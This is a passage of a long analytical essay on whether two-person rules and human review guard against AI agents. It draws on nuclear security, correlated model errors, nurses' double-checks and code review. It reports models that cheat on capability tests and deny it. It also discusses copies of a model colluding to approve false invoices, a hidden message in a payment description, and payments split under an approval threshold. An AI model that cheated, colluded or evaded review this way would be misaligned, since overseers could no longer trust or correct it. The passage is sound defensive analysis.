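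Interviews, a standard part of screening for nuclear duty, seem to work badly on AI models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, five models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). According to CyberScoop, the models did not acknowledge that they were cheating, and when users challenged them, they said the cheating was wrong less than half the time. Evaluators therefore have to rely on a model's behaviour, which they can observe only in the situations they think to set up.

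A model may behave well only in situations like its tests, so it could pass thousands of them and still falsify a town's accounts. Bad behavior may spread more readily. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) quotes a remark that similarly connects cheating on minor tasks with problems where the stakes are higher. If this is right, a bad test result is better evidence than a good one. A town can reasonably reject a model that cheats in half its tests, but it shouldn't trust even a model that never cheats in them with the bank password.

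### Varying the threat and the model

Researchers could separate the effect of deterrence from that of clear instructions by extending Dreadnode's experiment. They would give every agent the same list of forbidden methods, but tell some that nobody would check their work, others that someone would check one run in 100, and others that someone would check every run. They would also vary the stated penalty, from none to failing the task to withdrawal of the model. If cheating fell as the stated chance of detection rose, deterrence would work on at least those models. If only the threat of failing the task reduced cheating, threats of withdrawal or retraining would be of little use.

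To find out whether screening works, auditors could search six months of complete logs from real use for the kinds of cheating that Gray Swan tests for. They would then check whether the models that cheated least in the tests also cheated least in real use.

To help resolve the dispute over structure, a company could also compare the best and worst models in the tests by giving both the same narrow permissions in a copy of its payment system, with the same person approving every payment. If both models caused about equally little harm, the check would not depend much on vetting the agent. If the worst model caused far more harm despite the restrictions, screening would prevent harm that the second approval could not.

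## Whether two AI systems count as two people

Another AI agent is the cheapest second party for a town whose AI agent pays the bills. The Australian-led guidance on agents already allows approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate. If the structural case is right, two systems with separate credentials should protect the town about as well as two employees. Critics expect the second system to approve much of what it should stop, because whatever caused the first system's error has probably affected the second too.

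The dispute is about independence, and a single number can express much of it.

### Missing the same payments

Suppose two checkers each miss a bad payment with probability *p*. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability *p*². Their misses may also coincide more often than that, and the correlation *r* measures how much more. It is 0 when a miss by one checker makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 when they always miss the same payments. For two equally good checkers, *r* is the extra chance of a joint miss, P(both miss) − *p*², divided by the largest value it could have, *p*(1 − *p*). Rearranging gives:

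P(both miss) = *p*² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*)

| Chance that each checker misses | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 (exact copies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

If the first checker misses a payment, the probability that the second also misses it is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*), where *p* is each checker's miss rate and *r* is the correlation between their misses. This is never less than *r*, so if *r* is 0.5, the second checker can at best halve the risk, however careful both are. Correlation matters far more between two very good checkers than between two mediocre ones.

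Two people are not fully independent either. At Minot, one crew after another trusted the crew before it, and nobody noticed the live warheads. A pair of AI systems should therefore have to be as independent as a real pair of employees, not fully independent (*r* = 0).

### Disloyal for the same reason

The same formula works for disloyalty if *p* is the chance that a party would go along with a harmful act. If one soldier in 100 is willing, both soldiers in a pair will be willing in one pair in 10,000 if their choices are independent, and in about one in 200 if *r* is 0.5. For two copies of one model that always behave alike, the figure is one in 100, the same as for a single copy, so the second copy adds no protection.

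A single event can give two people the same motive for betrayal. In June 1984 the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi sent forces against Sikh separatists who had taken over the Golden Temple in Amritsar. Officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound, but she refused because of how it would look. That October two of them killed her. According to Bunn and Sagan, one was a long-serving guard and her personal favorite, while the other was new. They would have looked quite different in a background check, but the crackdown had probably given both the same grievance.

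Two AI systems can share many more causes of disloyalty than two people can. Copies of a model have the same weights. Models from one developer may share training data and methods, and models from different developers may have learned from much of the same internet text or from each other's output. But nobody has measured *p* or *r* for disloyalty in AI systems, because that would require knowing which systems are disloyal.

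Even for exact copies, *r* may be below 1. One copy is instructed to pay invoices and the other to look for bad ones, so a flaw that appears in the first job may not appear in the second. For example, if training rewarded the paying agent too heavily for balanced books, a copy that only reviews payments may still have no reason to tolerate a false adjustment.

### The danger of asking

Suppose a town's manager wants the treasurer's help to steal $8,000 and offers to split it. The manager gains $4,000 if the treasurer agrees, and loses a job and some years of freedom, worth perhaps $400,000, if the treasurer goes to the police. Even if the treasurer is certain to either accept the offer or report it, the manager should ask only if the chance of being reported is below about 1%. Few people know a colleague well enough to be that confident, and this uncertainty protects the town even when the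 treasurer is corrupt.

People do conspire despite the risk. Bunn and Sagan's figure of about 10% for insider conspiracies comes from *Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990), a RAND study for the US Energy Department. The study's own count is higher. Of 62 crimes, 12 (19%) were conspiracies among insiders and another eight involved several insiders working with outsiders, so nearly a third involved more than one insider. The researchers chose crimes that resembled possible attacks on nuclear sites and dropped cases where companies would not cooperate, so these figures are not rates for insider crime in general. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found more than one perpetrator in nearly half of its fraud cases.

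Managers of nuclear sites may underestimate this danger. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey of nuclear security experts in which nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Yet in 1998 such a group tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities.

Hoffman and colleagues also found that ordinary staff conspired with one another more often than managers did. They suggest that daily teamwork builds trust, which makes it less risky to propose a crime. In most of the insider conspiracies, nobody needed an accomplice to reach the money or goods, and the accomplices mainly gave each other courage. Some of the groups were large, and at least one had about 50 people. Ten of the 12 conspiracies continued over an extended period.

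A guard recently promoted to captain at an armored-car company used his position to process his son's job application under a false name, because the son had a criminal record in another state. He arranged for the two of them to work together, and they robbed an armored car. Many AI agents can start other agents to help with a task. An agent that may choose its reviewer, or write the reviewer's instructions, has the same power as the captain.

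### A supervisor who can be bought

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole analyzed what an employer can do about collusion between a worker and a supervisor. In his model, the worker knows how easy the job is and wants the employer to think it is harder. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job is easy. The supervisor can hide this proof but can't forge it, so the worker may pay the supervisor to hide it.

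Any bribe has an upper limit, which is the amount the worker would lose if the owner saw the proof. The owner can therefore prevent the deal in two ways:

1. Reward the supervisor for the proof by at least as much as the worker would pay to bury it.
2. Reduce what the worker could gain, so that a smaller reward is enough.

In the town, a manager who submits a fake $8,000 invoice could be willing to pay the treasurer who discovers it up to $8,000 to keep quiet. A reward of $8,000 for reporting the invoice would remove the treasurer's temptation to accept, and so would a rule that keeps unusual payments small. Tirole assumed that the worker and supervisor could make a side deal that both would keep. Real conspirators can't enforce such a deal in court, so the model probably makes collusion between people look easier than it is.

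Collusion may be easier between copies of an AI model than between two people. If both copies have the same lasting goal, such as keeping the model in use, neither has to bribe the other, because an act that serves one copy's goal also serves the other's. A reward for reporting would have to be something the reviewing copy valued more than that goal, and nobody knows what that might be. Reducing the gain from collusion still works, because a hard limit on payments holds even if the two copies cooperate fully.

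The answer changes if each copy cares only about its score on its current task. If one agent scores well when its payments go through and another scores well when it finds bad payments, they have opposite interests, even if they are the same model. Developers can set up a contest like this on purpose, but it is much harder to find out whether training produced agents that care about their own scores or agents that share a goal.

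### What is left of the risk between copies

An AI agent that wants a copy's help can predict the copy's response better than the manager can predict the treasurer's, because it can consider how it would respond itself. It may not need to propose a plan, since two copies that reason alike could settle on the same one separately. If the paying agent would approve a certain kind of false invoice as a reviewer, it can submit one, expecting its copy to approve it.

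An agent that proposes collusion to the reviewer still takes some risk. It can't easily tell whether the reviewer is a copy, a different model or a person running a test. The reviewer also has other instructions and may have seen other documents, so the agent's guess about its response may be wrong. If the town lets the agents communicate only through a channel that a separate system records, an auditor could read any open proposal. To prevent such proposals, the town could give the reviewer the invoice and the delivery note but no free-text message from the paying agent, though the agent could still disguise a message in the payment description.

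A dishonest person may find it even easier to get approval from an AI reviewer than from a human one. A manager can ask the treasurer to approve a fake invoice only once, and the treasurer will remember the request. But a manager with access to the same model outside work can test hundreds of wordings there, with no risk of being reported, and submit only one that gets through. The town can make this harder by keeping the reviewer's model and instructions secret, and by sending every refusal to someone outside the manager's control so that the manager can't keep retrying unnoticed.

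### When more guards give less security

People who protect nuclear sites have argued about a similar problem. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan (2004) warned that more guards could make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons.

Redundant parts can all fail from a single cause, which is called common-mode failure. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Don Norman, 2004), a summary of Sagan's argument, gives the example of the DC-10 airliner, whose redundant hydraulic lines all ran through the same part of the fuselage. An accident there destroyed every one. Extra parts can also introduce new ways to fail. A plane with four engines is less likely than a plane with two to lose them all, but more likely to have one catch fire and bring it down. Similarly,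 an additional guard may turn out to be working for the attackers.

Another problem is shirking, in which people check less thoroughly when they know that others will check too. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. Norman suspects that nobody noticed partly because there were so many reviewers.

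Sagan's remaining reason is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take bigger risks. Suppose a town adds a second AI checker. Each checker misses 10% of bad payments, and their misses are correlated with an *r* of 0.5. The town feels safer, so it raises the agent's payment limit from $8,000 to $40,000. With one checker and the old limit, a bad payment at the limit cost the town $800 on average (10% of $8,000). With two checkers and the new limit, it costs $2,200 (5.5% of $40,000).

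Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect one another but doubted that adding them usually does harm. Adding guards can give a small force enough people for a two-person rule. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the site is in serious trouble, whereas one traitor among 20 guards would make little difference. Guards who expect to win are also more likely to stay and fight.

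Bunn also showed how much Sagan's warning about shirking depends on assumed numbers. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every guard. Bunn tried reducing each guard's effectiveness by 15%, or by 5%, of its current level instead. If any one guard can stop an attack and the guards fail independently, the results are:

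| Number of guards | Each extra guard takes off 15 points | Each extra guard takes off 15% | Each extra guard takes off 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn noted that no public data could show which column is most accurate, and suggested collecting some from mock attacks. None of the columns includes common-mode failure, which would lower the values in the later rows of every column.

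In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found support for two of them. The conference version of the model started with eight guards at sites that needed ten, and managers hired more whenever security seemed too low. Infiltration became more likely as the guard force outgrew the managers' capacity to oversee it. Security improved at first, then fell before it reached the target, so the managers hired still more guards. Shirking alone wasted money without making the sites less safe, but it made infiltration worse by increasing the need to hire. Overcompensation alone did not backfire, though it left the sites more exposed to infiltration. The decline in security largely disappeared when managers expanded oversight along with the guard force.

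The simulation shows what would happen if Sagan's mechanisms were roughly as strong as Ghaffarzadegan assumed. It can't show that they are that strong, and it also relies on a strong assumption that each infiltrator makes the attackers much more powerful. The advice about oversight is still sensible, and it seems easy to forget when a second agent costs a few cents per invoice.

AI agents affect each part of this debate differently. They strengthen Bunn's point about numbers, because even a town with three employees can now have a second check on every payment. AI systems may also shirk, which developers can easily test by telling a model in half of the trials that someone else will check its work. Overcompensation is a mistake by the people in charge, so that risk stays the same. Common-mode failure is the problem most likely to get worse, and researchers have begun to measure it.

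### How often models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how hundreds of models answered thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%. On another leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, where random choice would give 13%. Models had more errors in common if they came from the same company, had the same underlying design or were similar in size. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

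These percentages measure how similar two models' answers are when both are wrong, so they are not values of *r*. A payment checker can be wrong about a bad payment in only one way, by approving it. How well a two-person rule works depends on how often both checkers are wrong about the same payment.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers had ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. In the simulation, about 20% received none, so the employers' decisions were far from independent.

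Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured *r* directly for nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, or which of two explanations fitted a story better. Their average correlation was between 0.33 and 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

Effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*)

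With *k* = 9 and *r* = 0.39, the nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. In one test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Some overlap in errors is expected because some items are hard for every judge, but differences in difficulty explained at most about a third of the shortfall in accuracy.

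Kohli gives higher figures for people, between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. This supports the critics, but the comparison somewhat favors people because the test counted the answer most people chose as correct.

Kohli tested models from 2024 and 2025. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested a newer group of 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on two sets of questions. The table shows the correlations and what they would mean for two payment checkers that each miss 10% of bad payments.

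| Pair of models | *r* on a mix of easier tests | Both miss | *r* on a harder test | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same vendor | 0.53 | 5.8% | 0.40 | 4.6% |
| Different vendors | 0.46 | 5.1% | 0.38 | 4.4% |

If each checker misses 10% of cases, two independent checkers would both miss 1%, and two exact copies would both miss 10%. By these figures, adding a second model removes roughly half of the misses, and buying it from another vendor removes only a little more.

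Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). Even a careful statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted less than half that rate. A company that plans to use five or ten AI checkers together therefore can't rely on pairwise correlations to estimate how much protection they will provide.

A rising *r* is not necessarily bad. Suppose better models reduce *p* from 10% to 2% while *r* rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The chance that both checkers miss a bad payment falls from 4.6% to about 1.2%. The town is safer, although the second checker adds less protection relative to the first.

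### A vote or a veto

Many studies of AI panels count votes, which is a poor way to use a second party. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

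A two-person rule gives each party a veto, so only one of them has to notice a problem. Judging by the 98.4% figure, a veto could use knowledge that is lost in a majority vote. The drawback is false alarms. If each of 15 checkers independently objects to 2% of good payments, about 26% of good payments will draw at least one objection. Staff who have to sort through that many objections will probably start overriding them. False alarms are manageable with two or three checkers.

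### Judges that favor their own work

Correlated errors also distort how models grade each other. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. If the judge would have made the same mistake, it marks the mistake as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked down correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. A weak AI reviewer may therefore approve bad payments and block good ones.

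*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) studied the same judges' bias toward models that resemble them. According to Kim and colleagues, it too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Newer models still have this problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported that models preferred their own output to better human work. If an AI agent writes the explanation for a payment and a copy reviews it, the copy may find the explanation convincing for reasons unrelated to the payment. Hiding the author's name would not help if the reviewer responds to the style or reasoning itself.

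### Buying the second model elsewhere

Martin and Mercer propose having models from different vendors check each other, but they do not test the idea. The evidence suggests it would help a little in catching honest mistakes.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examined why pairing models from different families reduces shared error so little. The study covered 15 models from five families. It used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read from a model's internal activity whether the model treated a claim as true. With one kind of probe, the correlation between models (*r*) was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted hardly changed, from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

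The reason is that joint misses also depend on how good each checker is. When two checkers miss with different probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the formula becomes:

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*·√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)·*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose the town's first checker misses 10% of bad payments. The town could add a second model from the same family that misses 5%, with an *r* of 0.36, or one from another family that misses 10%, with an *r* of 0.26. Together, the two checkers would miss 2.9% of bad payments if the second came from the same family and 3.3% if it came from the other. A second model from a different vendor is a good choice only if it is also good at the job.

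Individual pairs varied much more than these averages, with some jointly accepting 0.5% of false claims and others 29%. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. Having different vendors is therefore weak evidence that two models are independent, and a buyer should measure how often the pair it intends to use makes the same errors.

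Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The tester gives both checkers a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If both checkers accept both claims, they share an error. A town could do this with statements about whether a payee matches the purchase order. The test misses errors when both checkers confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one. On three of the data sets, 8% to 37% of the answers two models agreed on were false, but the test could prove only 2% to 11% false. It would be even less useful against two systems with the same reason to lie consistently.

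The case for using different vendors to guard against disloyalty is probably stronger than these figures suggest. A dishonest employee at one developer could plant a hidden instruction in that company's model, but would find it much harder to plant one in a competitor's. A mistake in one company's training may also affect only that company's models. Other causes affect models from several companies, such as the practice of rewarding models for high scores, or hostile text that works on many models. We can't tell from quiz results which kind of cause is more common.

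A second vendor also adds a risk, because some harmful acts need only one party. If each of two independent models has a 1% chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one is disloyal is almost 2%, compared with 1% for two copies that always behave alike. A disloyal model can't approve a payment alone, but it could leak the town's invoices. The reviewing model should therefore see only the information it needs to judge the payment, and have no means of sending that information anywhere else.

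### One person and one AI system

A person and an AI system have less in common than any two models. They learned in different ways, and no planted instruction or bad training run affects both. In Kohli's results, all nine models were wrong on 51 items. The right answer was defined as the one most people chose, so a randomly selected person would often have disagreed with the entire panel on those items. This suggests that people and models fail on different cases, though it is weak evidence about which are better at reviewing payments.

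Pairing a person with an AI system also restores some of the risk of proposing collusion. If an AI agent asks a bookkeeper to overlook a payment, the bookkeeper may report it, and the agent can't predict the bookkeeper's answer from how it would respond itself. The protection is weaker when the bookkeeper proposes the collusion, since a dishonest bookkeeper can first test the request on a copy of the model.

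The pair can become less independent over time. If the bookkeeper reads the agent's recommendation before looking at the invoice, the bookkeeper may repeat the agent's mistake, and *r* rises even though the two have nothing else in common. Barrett and colleagues' design for the fictional company RobotCorp avoids this by hiding the agent's explanation during the first reading. Asking another copy of the agent for a second opinion also raises *r*. A person adds protection only by examining the payment, which becomes difficult when thousands arrive every day.

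The town could reasonably have a model from another vendor check every payment, and have a person also approve the few that could do serious damage. Two copies of the same model might still be worth using to catch slips, but the town should not count them as two parties when deciding how much money they may move.

### Testing pairs instead of single models

A company could measure *r* for the job it wants done. It would mix 1,000 bad payments into a much larger number of good ones and have five kinds of pairs review them, with each member working separately: two copies of one model, two models from one vendor, two models from different vendors, a model and a bookkeeper, and two bookkeepers. If each reviewer misses about 10% of the bad payments, two independent reviewers would both miss about 10 of them, a pair with an *r* of 0.5 would both miss about 55, and exact copies would both miss 100.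 A test of that size could distinguish these results. If models from different vendors did about as well as two bookkeepers, they should count as two people for honest mistakes.

The company would need a separate trial to test for collusion. It would instruct one agent to get bad payments approved and let it attach a note for the reviewer, who might be a copy of the agent, a different model or a bookkeeper. Only some agents would be told which kind of reviewer they had. If copies approved these payments much more often than other reviewers did, especially when the agent had been told its reviewer was a copy, the critics would be right about copies.

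The hardest quantity to measure is the correlation between two models' hidden flaws. Researchers could train several models from different developers on data that rewards false bookkeeping, without telling testers which models received it. They could then measure how often the same habit appears in models that share only this data, and whether an affected model still reports the habit in another. If the habit appeared often and affected models failed to report it in each other, a second vendor would give little protection against flaws in shared training data.

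## How much a human checker can check

A human checker shares fewer flaws with an AI agent than another AI system does, and can refuse or report an odd request. But an agent may produce more work in a day than a person can read in a week, and some of it may be too hard for the checker to judge.

If the structural case is right, this is mainly a staffing problem, because no action happens until the person approves it. Critics reply that a person who approves everything in effect lets the agent act alone. Hospitals have tested a similar question for years without AI.

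### Told the answer, or left to find it

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient gets it. Suppose a doctor prescribes 120 mg for a child, and the bottle contains 24 mg per milliliter. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription and the bottle and works out alone that the volume is 5 ml. In a primed check, the first nurse says that the volume is 5 ml and the second agrees. Both nurses sign the chart in either case, so the signatures don't show which kind of check they did.

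Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, recorded how often nurses double-checked doses and how often they made errors. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital, which required a double-check for 3,563 of them. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

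| What the nurses did when the hospital required a double-check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

A count of signatures would have shown excellent compliance, but the double-checked doses in this group were not significantly less likely to involve an error. The odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so the data are consistent with anything from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher. The range is wide partly because so few doses went without a check. With only 36 independent checks, we can conclude almost nothing about how well those work.

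A double-check was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses did one for 416 of them. In this group, double-checking was associated with fewer errors (an odds ratio of 0.71). PCHSS's *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*, a summary from the Australian research center where Westbrook works, gives the rates as 29 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 37 per 100 doses without a double-check. Perhaps a nurse who chooses to ask for a check has a particular doubt, so the colleague looks harder. Careful nurses may also ask for more checks, and they would have made fewer mistakes anyway.

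Other studies don't settle the matter. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) covers 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. Few of the 13 distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices agreed that good studies were scarce but still wanted hospitals to use independent checks selectively (*Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*). This is reasonable, because weak evidence for checks that are nearly always primed is not evidence against independent checks.

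*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) compared single and double checks in a simulation. Pairs of nurses found more errors than nurses working alone, but the pairs still missed many.

Nurses have understandable reasons for priming each other. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, calls the primed check "performative at best" and attributes it to a lack of people and time. Some nurses also thought a second check of a familiar medicine was pointless. One asked why anyone should repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found similar obstacles, including interruptions, crowded medication rooms and no free colleague.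 They also mention that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior nurse's work.

A bookkeeper who reads an AI agent's explanation before opening the invoice is primed by it, like the nurse who hears "5 ml." The bookkeeper may also hesitate to overrule a system that has been right for months, as a junior nurse hesitates to overrule a senior one. Hiding the explanation at first, as in the RobotCorp design, removes the priming with little effort. Time pressure is harder to remove because an independent check takes longer.

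### Alarms that were nearly always false

Guards at the Y-12 nuclear site had earned high ratings in exercises they knew about in advance. Early on July 28, 2012, three protesters, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at the site and reached the building that holds most of the US stockpile of highly enriched uranium. According to POGO, a group that monitors the US government, they sang and chanted until a single guard arrived 20 minutes later.

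DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how guards responded when alarms went off during a break-in by protesters. One officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another pointed a movable camera at the area but did not notice the protesters on the screen. A fixed camera covering the spot had been out of order for about six months. When officers heard hammering on the wall, they assumed it was a maintenance crew, because crews often turned up at odd hours without warning.

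POGO blames the guards' failure to respond on the routine false alarms and the broken cameras. The inspector general was more cautious, citing a senior official's view that false alarms, together with the habit of using guards to make up for broken equipment, "may have led to complacency." The inspector general also listed poor communication, delayed repairs and divided management, so we can't tell from the break-in how much harm the false alarms did by themselves.

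Still, ignoring an alarm can be a sensible response to experience. Suppose a monitor flags 40 of an AI agent's actions every working day, and only one flag a year points to a real problem. Over 250 working days the reviewer sees 10,000 flags. Someone who dismisses them all unread will be right 9,999 times, and will look faster than a colleague who investigates each one. Approval requests similarly encourage reviewers to approve without reading when nearly all the requests are fine.

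Federal overseers had also missed the decline at Y-12. They rated the site highly based on quarterly reports, which relied on the contractors' self-assessments. Testers checked that each security device was sending a signal, but not that all its features worked. An AI company that measures oversight by the share of actions with a recorded approval could make the same mistake.

A new security system at Y-12 gave operators significantly more false alarms. In a follow-up, DOE Office of Inspector General (2015) reported that the site had connected the system to old sensors and alarm wiring that were not fully compatible with it.

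### Twice the code, the same share withdrawn

Some of the most detailed data on people reviewing AI work come from software companies. A programmer who wants to change a product normally submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read before it goes in. If the change later causes trouble, somebody can revert it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Proposed changes per active developer rose from about 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. The share of changes that reverted earlier ones did not rise.

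That sounds as if the company got twice the work with no loss of quality. But the way it reviewed the work had changed a great deal:

| Share of proposed changes with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

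The number of changes people reviewed more than doubled, but the number they didn't review grew roughly ninefold. For every 100 changes early on, people reviewed 89, and nobody but the author reviewed the other 11. By the end, there were about 310 changes for every earlier 100. People reviewed about 211 of those and left about 99 unreviewed.

Reviewers also paid no less attention to AI-written changes than to others. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments, took about 20% longer from first review to completion, and were no less likely to get a human review.

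The flat revert rate is weaker evidence about review than it looks. The share of changes that end in a revert is roughly *p* × *q* × *d*, where *p* is the share of proposed changes with a serious fault, *q* is the chance that review misses the fault, and *d* is the chance that somebody later notices it and reverts the change. With *p* at 4%, *q* at 25% and *d* at 50%, the revert rate is 0.5%. If better AI models halve *p* while hurried review doubles *q*, the rate is still 0.5%. The rate would also stay flat if human review had never caught much, or if the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch.

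He and colleagues read their result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right for ordinary mistakes. They warn that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Reverts are even less useful for detecting deliberate harm. An agent that hid a back door in a product would succeed only if nobody noticed, so *d* would be close to zero and the revert rate would hardly move.

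Open-source projects show some of the same decline in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written changes. That gap disappears when the rates are weighted by contributor, so it may come from a small number of very active people. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators," the human review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents could have been the cause, so AI explains at most part of why it is lower.

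*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made jointly by a person and an AI tool were closed without any explicit review. About two thirds of these changes came from people who did not own the code they changed. Projects normally want to review a stranger's work more closely than a core member's, but these contributions went through faster and with less scrutiny.

All of these studies concern code, which can wait for review and which a project can often restore to an earlier version. Someone approving an agent's payments or deletions has less time and can't always undo a mistake, so hurried approvals would probably do more harm.

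### One hundred hours of review a day

Suppose a large city has an AI agent that proposes 2,000 actions a day, including payments, changes to records and emails to suppliers, and a reviewer needs three minutes to check each one properly. This is optimistic, since the nurses' double-checks took 6.4 minutes on average. Checking every action would still take 100 hours a day, which is about thirteen people reading for eight hours without a break.

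A single reviewer would have about 14 seconds per action. Suppose the reviewer recognizes nine in ten bad actions with three minutes for each, but only one in ten with 14 seconds. Skimming every action would then catch 10% of the bad ones. Reading a random 160 actions for three minutes each would catch about 7%, because the reviewer would never see the rest. Neither approach catches many bad actions, so the city has to decide which actions get three minutes.

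Suppose 80 of the 2,000 actions are payments above $10,000 and 400 are payments between $1,000 and $10,000. Another 20 are hard to reverse, such as deleting records, adding a supplier, changing a supplier's bank details or sending confidential files outside the city. The remaining 1,500 are small payments, ledger entries and routine emails.

| What a person must approve | Actions a day | Review time | What nobody reads first |
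|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2,000 | 100 hours | Nothing, if the reviewers keep up |
| Payments above $1,000 and the hard-to-reverse acts | 500 | 25 hours | Small payments, ledger entries and emails |
| Payments above $10,000 and the hard-to-reverse acts | 100 | 5 hours | The same, plus 400 payments of up to $10,000 each |
| Only the hard-to-reverse acts | 20 | 1 hour | Every payment to an existing supplier |

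With a $10,000 threshold, one person can manage the checking and still have time to question something odd. But 1,900 actions a day go through unread. If the 400 medium-sized payments average $4,000, they total $1.6 million a day.

An agent that knows the threshold can pay $40,000 as five payments of $8,000. The city can prevent this by applying the limit to running totals, so that the software holds any payment that would take a supplier's unapproved total for the month past $10,000. The short list of hard-to-reverse acts also requires a person to approve each new supplier and each change of bank details, so the agent can't simply invent a payee. It could still overpay an existing supplier that took part in the fraud, and the city would have to rely on later audits to find that.

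These limits work even when the reviewer is tired, which supports the structural case. But they work by taking decisions away from the reviewer. Protection for the 100 actions the reviewer still checks depends on how well the reviewer judges them.

### Harm that looks routine

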